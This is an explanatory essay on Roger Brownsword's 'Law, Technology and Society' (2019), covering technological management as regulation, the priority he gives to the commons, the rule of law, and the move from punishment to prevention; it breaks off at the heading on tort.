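# Roger Brownsword's "Law, Technology and Society" (2019): its argument and its reception

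## What the book argues and what it means by technological management

Roger Brownsword's *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) is a work of legal theory about a change in how regulators steer behaviour. Regulators have traditionally made rules and penalised people who break them. A newer approach is to design a product, place or process so that nobody can do the unwanted thing, or so that no human takes part in the activity at all. Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London and Bournemouth University, calls this technological management. He expects it to take over a growing share of the regulation now done through legal rules, and he thinks lawyers, who have mostly studied rules, should study it too.

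Routledge published the book in February 2019. It has about 350 pages, divided into three parts. Part One widens the object of study from law to the "regulatory environment", meaning all the signals, including rules and technical constraints, that public or private regulators use to steer conduct. Part Two takes three values that lawyers developed with rules in mind (the rule of law, the coherence of legal doctrine, and liberty) and reworks them for regulators who use technology instead. Part Three covers criminal law, tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), contract, and the law of privacy and data protection.

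King's College London submitted *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) to Britain's national research assessment, saying that the work behind it spanned some eight years and more than a dozen articles. One of these, Brownsword's *In the year 2061* (2015), gave the opening chapter its title and its forecast that by 2061 technological management will be a significant regulatory instrument alongside legal, moral and social norms. A later article, Brownsword's *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), restates much of the book's argument and explains some of its distinctions more concisely.

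### Hart's traffic light

The year 2061 is the centenary of *The Concept of Law*, in which the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart tried to explain how following a rule differs from behaving regularly. Someone who watches a road junction without knowing what the drivers think will notice that cars usually stop at a red light, and will soon be able to predict it. That record would be accurate, but it would leave out that a driver who accepts the rules of the road treats the red light as a reason to stop and a ground for criticising anyone who drives on. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules, and he built his account of law on it.

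Brownsword's opening chapter describes a passenger in a car that stops itself at a junction. The red light gives the passenger no reason to act, because the passenger has nothing to do. In an earlier lecture, *In the Year 2061*, Brownsword discussed Hart's ignorant observer, who sees that vehicles stop at red lights but misses drivers' internal attitude to the rules of the road. He predicted that by 2061 the observer's account would be correct, because the lights would determine whether vehicles stop and that internal attitude would no longer exist.

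The people who design the system, or who instruct its designers, still have to decide that cars ought to stop at junctions. But passengers no longer obey or disobey that decision, because their car cannot go through the light.

### The definition and the golf carts

*Law School 2061*, William Lucy's review of this book and its successor, quotes the definition of technological management from page 4: the use of technologies, typically in the design of products or places or the automation of processes, to manage certain kinds of risk by exclusion. A regulator may exclude either the possibility of an action or the people who would otherwise be involved, whether as rule-breakers or as innocent victims. Hart's junction in 2061 is an example of excluding people, because the car no longer has a driver who might jump the light. A fully automated production line is another, because it has no workers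 who might ignore a safety rule or lose a hand.

The book's main example of excluding an action is a golf club in Warwickshire that had trouble with joy-riders taking its carts. Taking a cart was already unlawful, but the law had not stopped them. A GPS fence did, because the carts would not run beyond it. The fence limited what joy-riders could do with a cart without changing their legal position.

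Brownsword distinguishes technological management from measures such as cameras, which the club could have used instead. Closed-circuit television makes it more likely that someone will see an offence, and DNA profiling makes it more likely that the police will identify the offender. Both strengthen a rule by making it riskier to break, but a determined or reckless person can still break it. The second chapter of *Law, Technology and Society* illustrates this distinction with a shop. An alarm that sounds when someone carries unpaid goods through the exit supports the rule against theft, whereas exit doors that stay shut until the customer has paid are technological management.

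A machine can also apply a rule without making disobedience impossible, as when software detects a badly parked car and issues a fine. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, an article on the legal theory of code, credits Brownsword with distinguishing three arrangements: humans who govern by rules with technical help, machines that take over rule-based decisions, and technological management. The automatic parking fine is an example of the second rather than the third because the motorist could still break the rule, however little human judgement goes into the fine.

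### From a regulator's view to a design

Brownsword describes the passage from rule to design in five steps, which the golf club can illustrate:

1. A regulator has a view about whether people should do a certain thing. The club thinks that nobody should drive its carts off the course.
2. The regulator could put that view into a rule. The club could forbid it, and the law of theft may already do so.
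3. The regulator uses technology in place of the rule, or directs others to use it. The club chooses the satellite fence.
4. The regulator means the design to carry the view into practice, so that people act as the rule would have had them act. The carts are to stay on the course.
5. People find themselves in surroundings whose immediate signals concern what they can and cannot do. The joy-rider meets a cart that has stopped.

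Brownsword calls this account highly schematic and says that practice will vary a great deal, above all in how openly regulators proceed and how much debate they allow about the underlying view and the choice of technology. Much of the book's difficulty comes from this variation in openness. Whereas a legislature has to publish its rules, which lets the public read and dispute them, a regulator who builds a constraint can keep the first four steps private, and the people it affects may encounter only the last.

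The design also need not match the rule behind it. Brownsword's fully managed shop has controls at the entrance as well as the exit, and the entrance controls keep out people whose profiles suggest that they are dishonest or unable to pay. These people have taken nothing, so they have not broken the law of theft. A design based on the rule "customers must not steal" now excludes customers who might steal. The fourth step therefore describes an intention, and one has to examine the shop's controls to find out whether they carry it out.

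### Mapping the regulatory environment

Most places mix rules and constraints. Brownsword's examples include Disney World, where the vehicles that carry visitors also serve as barriers, and hotels whose lifts will not move without a key card. His fullest example is the airport. Travellers there are subject to rules about parking, smoking and unattended bags, but the building also constrains them. To catch a plane, they have no practical choice but to follow a single track from check-in to boarding, through a zone with extensive identification and surveillance equipment.

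The 2019 article proposes two grids of four boxes each. The first covers the whole regulatory environment and classifies each instrument as a rule or a technology, and its source as public or private. Traffic law is a public rule, a golf club's dress code is a private rule, and the satellite fence is a private technology. The second grid covers only technological measures. It classifies them as soft if they assist a rule or hard if they remove an option, and as external or internal to the person. The fence is hard and external, and the shop alarm is soft and external. An internal measure would act on the make-up of the people concerned, and Brownsword treats designing people as a matter for the future.

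A theory of law can concentrate on legislatures and courts, but much technological management comes from companies, such as those that build copy protection into the works they sell. Brownsword therefore counts anyone who can steer conduct this way as a regulator, whether public or private. He also quotes the science-and-technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who says that centuries of legal and political theory deal with government by law, but nothing comparable sets out the principles on which technologies may govern.

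The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig was an early writer on this subject. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that the internet's software regulates its users as surely as statutes do, which he summarized as "code is law". He also contrasted the "East Coast" code that Congress enacts in Washington with the "West Coast" code that programmers write in California. Brownsword adopts this contrast, crediting Lessig, but rejects the slogan. In Brownsword's view, lawyers can keep thinking of law as rules, as long as they accept that what he calls the regulatory environment contains both law and code.

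A rule is normative because it states what people ought to do but leaves them able to do otherwise, while a locked door is non-normative because it fixes what they can do. Calling the door a law would blur this difference, which Brownsword wants lawyers to notice. It would also suggest that the standards by which people judge laws automatically apply to the door, when Brownsword thinks that someone has to argue for extending them, and devotes Part Two to doing so. He also covers more than the internet, which is Lessig's subject, and includes carts, shops and airports. He concedes that the basic idea is as old as fitting locks to doors, but bases his claim of novelty on the variety and sophistication of what regulators can now install and the prospect of large-scale automation.

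### Speed limits, from warning to enforcement

Measures to control road speed range from soft to hard. A roadside sign that flashes at speeding drivers is at the soft end. Although the sign is electronic, Brownsword classes its message as normative because it is about what the driver ought to do. A speed camera adds the likelihood of a penalty. A car that cannot exceed the limit is at the hard end. Lucy reads Brownsword as expecting regulators to soon stop exhorting drivers, once cheap and effective devices can hold every car to the limit.

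In the 2019 article, Brownsword interpreted a recent EU proposal as an example of technological management. Citing a report in *The Times* of 27 March 2019, he understood that the proposal would require all new cars to carry devices ensuring that they comply with speed limits.

The law in force does not fit that description. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), as consolidated to August 2026, makes "intelligent speed assistance" compulsory, but drivers must be able to switch the system off, and it must not affect their ability to exceed the speed it prompts. The obligation has covered new models since July 2022 and all new cars sold since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*.

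The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between a system that warns the driver and one that controls the car's speed. If they choose a flashing light followed by a sound, the sound begins after six seconds at a steady speed just over the limit, or after three seconds at 30 per cent over. It may last no longer than five seconds, to limit annoyance to the driver. A speed-control system must begin cutting the engine's power within a second and a half of the car passing the limit. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and manufacturers may not require the driver to floor the pedal. If the driver switches the system off, it comes back on the next time the car starts.

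By Brownsword's test, the device belongs at the soft end because drivers still have the practical option of breaking the limit. In one respect it is softer than a camera. It may not keep or transmit records of particular speeding incidents, except where the system needs them to work or other EU vehicle rules require them, so it does little to raise the odds of a fine. The Commission also requires manufacturers to explain in the user instructions that keeping to the actual limit remains the driver's responsibility. A driver can still treat the limit as a reason for keeping to it, as Hart's driver does.

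A late change in the law does not explain the misreading. BIL Sweden (2018), the Swedish car industry's association, quoted the Commission's original proposal, which allowed no off switch but did let the driver override the system with the accelerator. On 26 March 2019, the day before the *Times* report, FIA Region I announced in *EU agrees on new safety technologies in cars* (2019) that the provisional agreement would let drivers both override the system and switch it off.

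The concept still classifies the device correctly once the facts are known, but the example counts somewhat against the forecast, because European legislators had a chance to move speed limits towards the hard end and instead wrote the possibility of disobedience into the law. How heavily it counts depends on their reasons. FIA Region I, which represents motoring clubs, defended the override by arguing that these systems still relied on external conditions, and the Commission's test requires a system to identify the right limit over only 90 per cent of the distance driven. A hard limiter that mistook a motorway for a village street would be dangerous. If unreliability is the only objection, better sensors will remove it, and Brownsword's forecast will merely have been early.

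Better engineering would not answer some objections to technological management. Brownsword recalls the American proposal for cars that would not move unless the occupants had fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation expected it to save 7,000 lives a year, but Congress turned against it in 1974, in large part because its opponents regarded the private car as a private space.

The question remains open in Europe. *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, describes drivers who switch off the speed assistant and manufacturers who permanently cap their cars' top speed. Such a cap is technological management by a private regulator, though a crude form, because it ignores the limit on a given road. Auto Świat's *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy* reports leaked and unconfirmed Commission plans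 for a system that would brake speeding cars from 2030. If drivers could not override it, that system would be roughly what Brownsword took the 2019 proposal to be.

### The complexion of the environment

Brownsword calls the mix of signals in a regulatory environment its "complexion". Moral signals indicate whether an act is right or wrong, prudential signals whether it is in a person's interest, and practical signals whether it is possible. Moral and prudential signals are normative because they are addressed to people who could act otherwise.

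At the golf club, telling people that it is wrong to take others' property would be a moral signal, a camera over the cart park would be a prudential one, and the satellite fence would be a practical one. In pages that Lucy cites, Brownsword wants jurists to track a movement in this order, from the moral register to the prudential and then out of the normative registers altogether.

The movement begins with cameras, well before anyone installs a fence. Cameras leave theft possible, but a person who keeps away from the carts because of them is no longer acting on the belief that theft is wrong. Soft technology can therefore also change a community's complexion by changing why people comply. Offence counts may not show this change. A club might lose no carts for a year because its neighbours are honest, because they fear the cameras, or because the carts cannot leave the course, and Brownsword's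 concern for moral community depends on being able to distinguish these cases.

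## What limits regulators who rule by technology

Brownsword cares why the golf carts stay on the course because he thinks moral agents do the right thing freely and for the reason that it is right. A neighbour who could take a cart but leaves it alone out of respect for its owner meets that standard. Once the fence is up, the neighbour behaves the same way but no longer has the occasion to choose. One fence makes little difference to anyone's moral life, but Brownsword worries about a community that manages most conduct this way, so that its members seldom have to choose between right and wrong. He had already written about the "corrosion of moral community" in *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (2008), and he returns to it in the preface to the 2019 book.

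### Moral choice and its price

In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) examined the objection through Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Dr Brodsky uses aversion therapy on Alex, a teenage thug, until Alex can no longer do wrong. The chaplain protests that Alex can no longer make a moral choice either, and Brodsky replies that he only wants to cut crime. The chaplain would even say that it is better to choose wrong than to be conditioned to do right. Brownsword broadly sides with him but thinks this goes too far, because people have to be alive and reasonably safe before they can lead a moral life. He prefers the weaker claim that it is better to choose the right thing, for the right reason, than to be conditioned to do it.

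Even the weaker claim means accepting that some people will come to harm, because nobody can choose to do right unless doing wrong is possible. Brownsword considered two compromises. Under one, regulators would use technology only to detect offences and catch offenders. He saw that near-certain punishment would crowd out moral reasons, and that Alex would remain free to commit a murder that no penalty could make up for. Under the other, regulators would design out only the acts that most seriously threaten people's basic interests and would leave minor mischief possible. He reached no firm conclusion. The second compromise is also hard to reconcile with his later suggestion that a community might keep rules and human officials for the core of the criminal law, because the acts a community has most reason to prevent are often the ones it most wants its members to reject on moral grounds.

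Brownsword concedes that safety measures raise less concern than measures against serious crime. This seems right for a guard that keeps a factory worker's hand away from a blade, because the worker loses a chance to be careful but hardly a chance to be good. It seems less right for a car that cannot speed, because a driver who slows down near a school may be doing so for the children's sake. The concern depends on whether people had moral reasons for the conduct that the design now enforces, not on whether it is called a safety measure.

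Two examples bear on how many such occasions a person needs. Lucy, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, compares agency to playing the piano, because people get better at it with practice and worse without. Frequent technological management therefore gives people less room to develop it. Brownsword takes his example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their conduct is good, and Brownsword doubts that they are moral beings at all. Both examples give reason to worry about the total amount of technological management, but neither sets a threshold, and a regulator who looks at one fence at a time will always find that plenty of choices remain.

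### Liberty and the seat belt

A device that mainly protects the person it constrains may escape the moral objection and still infringe liberty. One example is the seat-belt interlock, the device for immobilising cars that Congress rejected in 1974. Brownsword takes its history from the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. The Department of Transportation expected the interlock to save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Its supporters compared it to vaccines and to guards on machines. The comparison alarmed opponents, who thought private cars were different from diseases and workplaces and feared that the same reasoning could justify ever more regulation.

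Whether a seat-belt interlock restricts liberty more than a law with a fine depends on what liberty is. On one strict view, which Lucy associates with the philosopher Hillel Steiner, people are unfree to do something only if it is impossible for them. A fine then leaves a motorist free to drive unbelted, but an interlock does not. On the more common view, the threat of a penalty also restricts freedom, so the interlock differs from the fine mainly in restricting it more thoroughly. Brownsword distinguishes paper options, which rules remove, from practical options, which design removes, and wants the ideal of liberty to cover both.

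Congress rejected the interlock after a political argument, and a later Congress with different views about private cars could revive it. Brownsword looks for limits that depend less on a legislature's current views.

### Three ranked responsibilities

Regulators usually defend a measure by saying that it strikes an acceptable balance between competing interests. Brownsword's *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021) explains his dissatisfaction with this defence through an example from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The Council had to weigh pregnant women's interest in informed choice about prenatal testing against the interests of disabled people and future children, and it recommended a fairly restrictive approach. Brownsword finds this reasonable, but he could say the same of a much more permissive recommendation, and balancing gives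 him no way to choose between them.

His remedy is to rank what regulators are responsible for. The book sets out the ranking in its fourth chapter, and the 2019 article restates it:

1. Regulators must protect the commons, the conditions that any human community presupposes. This responsibility is the same everywhere, and no community may bargain it away.
2. They must respect the fundamental values that make a community the particular one it is. Brownsword thinks there would be uproar in Britain if the government put health service patients' data into a transatlantic trade deal, because people would see it as a betrayal of the kind of healthcare community they belong to.
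3. They must find an acceptable balance of legitimate interests. One example is the liability of internet companies for what their users post. Strict liability might stifle useful services and full immunity would invite abuse, so most legal systems grant immunity until the company knows about the illegal content.

A higher responsibility always outranks a lower one. Where a community has made human rights fundamental, they override ordinary interests as "trumps", a term Brownsword borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The commons takes priority even over these rights.

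The commons has three parts. The first is what human beings need to exist, such as food, water, shelter, and protection from disease and assault. The second is what they need to be agents: enough trust and predictability to make plans, and enough freedom to choose their own ends and form their own identity. The third is the conditions for moral agency, which Vallor's Athens lacks. Brownsword uses novels to illustrate the difference between existence and agency. Human existence is in danger in Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, whereas the people of *1984* and *Brave New World* survive but have lost much of their agency.

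Brownsword's argument for giving the commons priority runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have biological needs, and most planets would not meet them.
2. Human beings are also agents, who form plans alone and together.
3. Their plans often conflict, but every plan needs a setting in which people can live, choose and act.
4. The conditions that make up this setting are neutral between plans.
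5. So anyone who values anything must value these conditions.
6. Regulators must therefore give them the highest priority.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is also plausible, but valuing something as a means is not the same as ranking it first. For example, a martyr needs to be alive to serve a cause but may still value the cause more than staying alive.

The sixth step needs further argument. Someone who needs certain conditions has a reason to want them for themselves. Sometimes this is enough. Nobody can keep a stable climate to themselves, for example, so self-interest and the common interest coincide. But a government can provide shelter, medical treatment and protection from assault to some people and not to others. A rich person behind a high wall could value all three and still object to paying for anyone else's. Brownsword gets from one person's needs to everyone's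 by appealing to agents who reason impartially and therefore see that every human being has a stake in the commons. But impartiality is already a moral premise, or close to one, and the person behind the wall has not accepted it.

Brownsword can draw on his earlier work to defend the sixth step. Bournemouth University's *Professor Roger Brownsword* describes his collaboration of more than twenty years with the legal theorist Deryck Beyleveld on a "morally-driven approach to law", whose foundations appeared in *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986). A reader who shares that approach will find the step easy to accept. To persuade other readers, one could argue that people who claim these conditions simply because they are agents must accept the same claim from every other agent. The person behind the wall may answer that they are just looking after themselves, not claiming a right to anything.

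Brownsword compares the regulator's first duty with the doctor's maxim "first, do no harm". That comparison supports a ban on damaging the commons, but he also asks regulators to promote the commons, and he counts whatever medical treatment is available to the sick as a human need. A duty to meet that need would require much more than avoiding harm.

Someone indifferent to morality has even less reason to accept the third part of the commons. Such a person wants neighbours who behave predictably and do no harm, whether or not they act from conviction, and would be content in Vallor's Athens. Brownsword maintains that the commons comes first from any practical viewpoint, prudential or moral, but he describes its third part as serving "an aspirant moral community", which rather suggests that it appeals to people who already want one. He could reply that any agent needs to be able to set rules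 and follow them, and that a community can hardly let this ability decay in moral matters while preserving it in others. That may be true, but it is a psychological claim that would need evidence. This matters because the moral objection to pervasive technological management rests mainly on the third part of the commons.

The ranking also does not resolve conflicts within a tier, as *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* acknowledges. Suppose that rules cannot keep humanity within the planet's limits and regulators turn to large-scale engineering of the climate. Failure could make matters worse, while success could reduce the room for free choice, which also belongs to the commons. Brownsword's remark that life comes before a moral life suggests that existence should take priority. But applied freely, that principle would justify a great deal of technological management,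 because so many safety measures save some lives. The seat belt example shows how much depends on classification. The interlock should have prevailed over any appeal to the privacy of the car if 7,000 deaths a year are a threat to the conditions of existence, but Congress was entitled to refuse it if they are a risk that a community may choose to run.

### Fuller's principles without rules

The ranking concerns what regulators may do to people. For Brownsword, the rule of law also concerns how they exercise power, and on this he starts from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller thought of law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and in *The Morality of Law* he set eight requirements for it. Rules should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should keep to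 the rules they have announced. Lucy explains that these requirements follow from the choice to govern by rules. People cannot take guidance from a rule that is secret, that changes every week or that officials ignore.

Most of Fuller's principles are hard to apply when there is no rule to follow. The fence at the golf club cannot apply to last week's joy-rides, and it makes little sense to ask whether a joy-rider is able to obey it. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asked whether the principles could apply to technological management at all. By 2019 he had concluded that regulators should follow the spirit of the principles.

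His reason is that the rule of law is a compact in which those who govern must stay within the limits of their authority and, if they do, citizens should respect their decisions. Both duties still matter when regulators use technology to restrict what people can do. This is still an exercise of power, and it may be more dangerous than an openly coercive rule because people may not notice it. The citizens' duty is harder to picture when hardly anyone can defy the constraint, but presumably it forbids tampering, such as pulling the satellite receiver out of a golf cart.

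### Eight conditions and a drone fence

In the 2019 article, Brownsword proposes eight conditions that he thinks "merit serious consideration", but he declines to draw up a model rule of law for every community. An incident he describes elsewhere in the article can illustrate what the conditions require.

Shortly before Christmas 2018, London's Gatwick airport closed for two days after reports of an unauthorised drone near the airfield. Lucy notes that there were witnesses but no recorded footage, and that some people doubt there was a drone. The British Airline Pilots' Association wanted larger exclusion zones and better enforcement. The government promised the police new powers and widened the no-fly zone to three miles. Others hoped for a technical solution, a geo-fence that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. According to Lucy, the air traffic company NATS said in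 May 2019 that most modern, high-end drones already had one in their software.

The right-hand column below is an illustration and not Brownsword's own analysis.

| Condition | What it might mean for a drone geo-fence |
|---|---|
| The measure must not damage the commons | The fence protects air passengers' lives and takes little away from anyone's ability to plan and choose |
| It must fit the community's constitutive values | A community that values human judgement might let owners appeal to a person when the software wrongly grounds a drone |
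| The public must be able to debate it | People should hear the case for the fence, its costs and its risks, and discuss whether rescue services need an override |
| Regulators must keep to the agreed limits | If the public agreed to a fence around airports, officials may not use it to clear drones from a demonstration |
| Someone must be accountable | Owners and bystanders need to know who answers for a fence that fails or brings down a drone: the manufacturer, the airport or the regulator |
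| It must reach no further than the equivalent rule | The fence should end where the legal zone ends and should let authorised flights through |
| It must not trick or trap people | Owners should know about the fence before they buy or fly the drone |
| Private use must face public scrutiny | Manufacturers who write the software and update its maps should have to answer to the same principles |

Under Brownsword's condition about tricks and traps, where people can normally treat any available act as permitted, regulators should not punish them for doing it in good faith. But older and cheaper drones may have no fence to keep them out of the forbidden zone. While such drones are in use, an owner cannot infer permission to fly from the drone's ability to take off. The regulator would have to tell owners plainly that the legal zone still applies, or stop punishing those who reasonably relied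 on the technology.

Matching the design to the equivalent rule can also be difficult. The match is fairly easy for a circle around an airport, but many legal rules use standards such as "reasonable care" that give an engineer no precise boundary to copy. In other cases there may be no rule to copy, because a private company has gone straight to the design. *The regulatory environment*, the book's second chapter, describes an underlying rule that the regulator "could" have made. Someone would have to reconstruct that rule before checking the design against it. The fully managed shop shows why the check is worthwhile, since its entrance controls reach further than the rule against theft.

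Some of the conditions are also weaker than the table suggests. Public debate is a condition for communities committed to deliberative democracy, and its outcome need only be reasonable in the weak sense that a rational regulator could adopt it in good faith. Brownsword says a community "might" stipulate the limit on reach if it fears that technological measures will gradually spread. Only the protection of the commons is compulsory for every community.

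### Coherence and the courts

Lawyers have traditionally wanted the rules of a legal system to make sense together, and coherentism is the mind-set that puts this first. Brownsword thinks that judges absorbed in the consistency of doctrine could overlook damage to the commons. Regulatory-instrumentalism, which asks whether measures work, would not be enough either, since a measure can work and still harm the conditions for agency. He keeps the ideal of coherence but changes what it applies to. In a passage that Lucy quotes from page 178, he says that coherence should relate to the full range of regulatory responsibilities and that the check should cover every mode of regulation, public or private. A geo-fence is coherent in this sense if it is compatible with the commons, with the community's own values and with a defensible balance of interests.

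Courts would apply much of this check. Brownsword expects them to review technical measures against the rules that authorise them, and above all against the duty to protect the commons. Some complaints would be familiar. If a regulator imposed the drone fence without consulting people who had good reason to expect consultation, a court could handle their complaint much as it handles those about ordinary decisions.

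In other cases, judges would have to decide which tier an interest belongs to. Brownsword's example is privacy. If privacy is one interest among many, a community may trade it for something else, and the acceptable trade may change with social habits. A community may also make privacy a fundamental right, which puts it in the second tier. But if people need some privacy to develop and act as agents at all, it belongs to the commons. Neither an individual nor a majority could then reasonably consent to its loss, except to protect a more important part of the commons. The same surveillance system could therefore be acceptable or forbidden depending on how a court understands privacy, and the court cannot use the ranking to decide which understanding is correct.

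Courts also depend on someone bringing a case, which is less likely when people do not realise that a design has removed an option. Brownsword adds that courts usually lack the resources and the mandate to assess the risks of a new technology. In Britain, chance largely determines who examines a new technology first. He therefore favours a standing body that would examine emerging technologies, watch for harm to the commons and inform public debate before disputes reach judges or legislators. He mentions the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British government announced in 2017, as a possible model.

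## What happens to criminal law, tort and contract

Brownsword divides the history of law's response to new technologies into two disruptions. The first began with industrialisation, when machines such as trains and cars made existing rules look inadequate and lawyers had to amend them or write new ones. In the second, which he associates with the present century, regulators came to see technology as something they could use instead of rules. The Gatwick drone incident prompted both kinds of response, a rule widening the no-fly zone and calls for a technological barrier, or geo-fence.

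Brownsword argues that technology brings both more law and less. The first of his two disruptions tends to add law. When Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards pioneered in vitro fertilisation, which led to the birth of Louise Brown in 1978, they broke no law, but no law explicitly authorised the technique. After an inquiry by the Warnock Committee, Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which governs access to treatment and the licensing of embryo research. The second disruption can make rules redundant. Many motorists use their phones at the wheel despite the danger, but a ban will have no drivers to apply to once cars drive themselves.

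A design may free the public from one rule while giving manufacturers many more to follow. A country that dropped its ban on phoning at the wheel would still need rules for approving driverless cars and for compensating the people they injure. Even the EU's modest speed assistant required detailed law on when its warning may sound and for how long.

### Three mind-sets and a runaway child

The disruptions also affected how lawyers and officials reason. Brownsword describes three mind-sets, the oldest of which is coherentism. Coherentists value consistent doctrine. They start from general principles and try hard to fit new technologies into existing categories. For example, they ask whether an email is instantaneous, like a telephone call, or delayed, like a letter, because the answer may settle when a contract was formed. They do not ask whether the law achieves a policy purpose. Brownsword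 thinks judges and litigators naturally reason this way.

Regulatory-instrumentalists ask what works. They accept special laws for new technologies, and if one measure fails they try another. Brownsword's example is the European Commission, which cared much more about removing obstacles to cross-border trade and giving consumers a high level of protection than about tidying up contract doctrine. People with a technocratic mind-set are equally interested in purposes but look for a technical solution before they draft a rule. The two groups differ little when technology only helps to enforce a rule, but they diverge when technocrats use it to make breaking the rule impossible.

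Brownsword compares the three using a case invented by the lawyer John Frank Weaver in *Robots Are People Too* (2014). A robot babysitter at a Japanese shopping mall is watching a child responsibly, but the child runs out of the care area and trips an elderly woman. Should the parents be liable?

A coherentist would start from fault, causation and the duty to repair a wrong, and would ask whether it was fair, just and reasonable to make the parents pay. Communities might disagree about that. A regulatory-instrumentalist would have wanted an agreed compensation scheme in place before the mall got a licence for the robot or parents could use it, and that scheme would now determine who pays. A technocrat would try to make the collision impossible, perhaps with an invisible fence that stopped children at the edge of the care area, as the satellite fence stops golf carts.

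The fence would be the best outcome for the woman if it worked, but if it failed, she would still be injured and someone would still have to decide who should pay. The technocrat's answer therefore reduces the number of cases that need the other two answers without replacing either of them. It alone raises the question of what an invisible fence would have to do to a running child.

Brownsword thinks coherentism suits stable communities but is too slow for the present one. He develops the point by answering the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who told an early conference on the law of cyberspace that a course on that subject made no more sense than a course on "the law of the horse". Easterbrook thought students would do better to learn property, contract and tort, and then apply them to horses or computers. Brownsword replies that legislators, especially in Europe, have since written a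 good deal of law specifically for new technologies. He concedes that Easterbrook's method may still be an efficient way to teach, but objects that it distracts students from what technology is doing to law as a whole.

With coherentism set aside, regulatory-instrumentalism becomes his plausible default, within the limits of his ranked responsibilities and with a technical solution always worth considering.

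### Crime: from punishing to preventing

Criminal lawyers traditionally held that nobody should be guilty of an offence without a guilty mind, such as an intention to do harm. From the middle of the nineteenth century, courts in England and the United States made exceptions for what the American scholar Francis Sayre called public welfare offences. Sellers of adulterated food, owners of vehicles with broken lights and businesses that polluted rivers could be guilty without proof of intent or negligence. In 1933, Sayre connected these offences with fast cars, factories and skyscrapers, and saw them as a sign of growing concern for collective interests. Brownsword regards most of them as little more than a tax on business, which also saved prosecutors the work of proving intent.

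The criminal law had thus split into a part that still rested on blame, which lawyers tended to think of as "real" crime, and a part that already managed risk. That history makes the next step less surprising. An official who punishes a dairy for bad milk without asking whether anyone was at fault mainly wants the milk to be safe, and would presumably prefer a machine that could not bottle bad milk to punishing the dairy.

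Brownsword expects criminal law to move generally from punishing offences to preventing them. *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction*, by Beyleveld and Brownsword, examines what should restrain this shift. Its examples of prevention include surveillance cameras, digital locks, and the spikes and water sprinklers that some owners install to keep rough sleepers away. Beyleveld and Brownsword share a worry that the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt raised in 2007. He argued that new techniques of prediction were shaping ideas of just punishment, which ought instead to guide the choice of techniques. In 2014 the criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner described in more detail the conflict between a state's duty to protect people from harm and its duty to treat them as responsible agents and presume them innocent. Preventing harm may mean acting on weak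 evidence or against someone who has done nothing.

False positives can be a serious problem in profiling. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100,000 people visit Brownsword's fully managed shop and one in a thousand intends to steal. The entrance controls recognise 90 per cent of the thieves and mistake only 5 per cent of the honest customers for thieves, which would make the profile rather good. It would still turn away 4,995 honest people along with 90 thieves. More than 98 per cent of those excluded would be false positives, and it would be scandalous for a court to convict on such evidence.

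The shop could answer that it has convicted nobody, that it has managed a risk, and that being turned away from a shop is less serious than a criminal record. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss this sort of objection when they ask whether the presumption of innocence has any place in preventive justice. The strength of the objection depends a lot on the circumstances. One shop's mistake is an annoyance, but if every food shop in a town bought the same profile, people wrongly turned away would suffer more than most convicted shoplifters do. They would also struggle to clear their names, because someone kept out of a shop cannot prove that they would have paid.

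Beyleveld and Brownsword's own answer is the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth's fuller version of the argument that agents who claim the conditions of agency for themselves must grant them to everyone. Gewirth starts from the premise that people who want to achieve something must either pursue the necessary means or give up the aim, so every agent has reason to defend what all aims require, including accurate information and enough mental equilibrium to act. He infers that agents must claim a right to these things, which would oblige other people not to interfere and sometimes to help.

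Beyleveld and Brownsword acknowledge that some sceptics reject the step from having a reason to claiming a right, as the rich person behind the high wall would. They offer these sceptics the less ambitious argument that people who already hold some moral view may find that acting on it presupposes Gewirth's principle. This will not persuade someone with no moral views, but it may be enough for the governments that have signed human rights treaties, which are also the most likely to listen.

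If the argument works, the shop's distinction between convicting people and managing risk matters less, because the same rights would govern both, and an honest customer whom the controls kept out could complain in either case. Beyleveld and Brownsword still think a community's regulators may design crime out where the measure is compatible with the community's governing moral principles and forms part of the account it gives of itself as a moral community.

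If a community did keep breakable rules for core crimes, as Brownsword suggests it might, the criminal law's old distinction between offences that require a guilty mind and offences that don't gives a rough idea of which crimes could count as core. Convicting someone for broken headlights never required proof of a guilty mind, so a car that will not start until its owner replaces the bulb takes away little of moral importance. Theft does require a guilty mind, but Brownsword's favourite example of technological management, the fence around the golf course, deals with people who take other people's property. Either the fence is a mistake, which he does not seem to think, or a community may make some instances of a core crime impossible as long as it leaves others possible. The second reading is more sensible but gives a regulator much less guidance.

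### Tort: from fault to agreed risk

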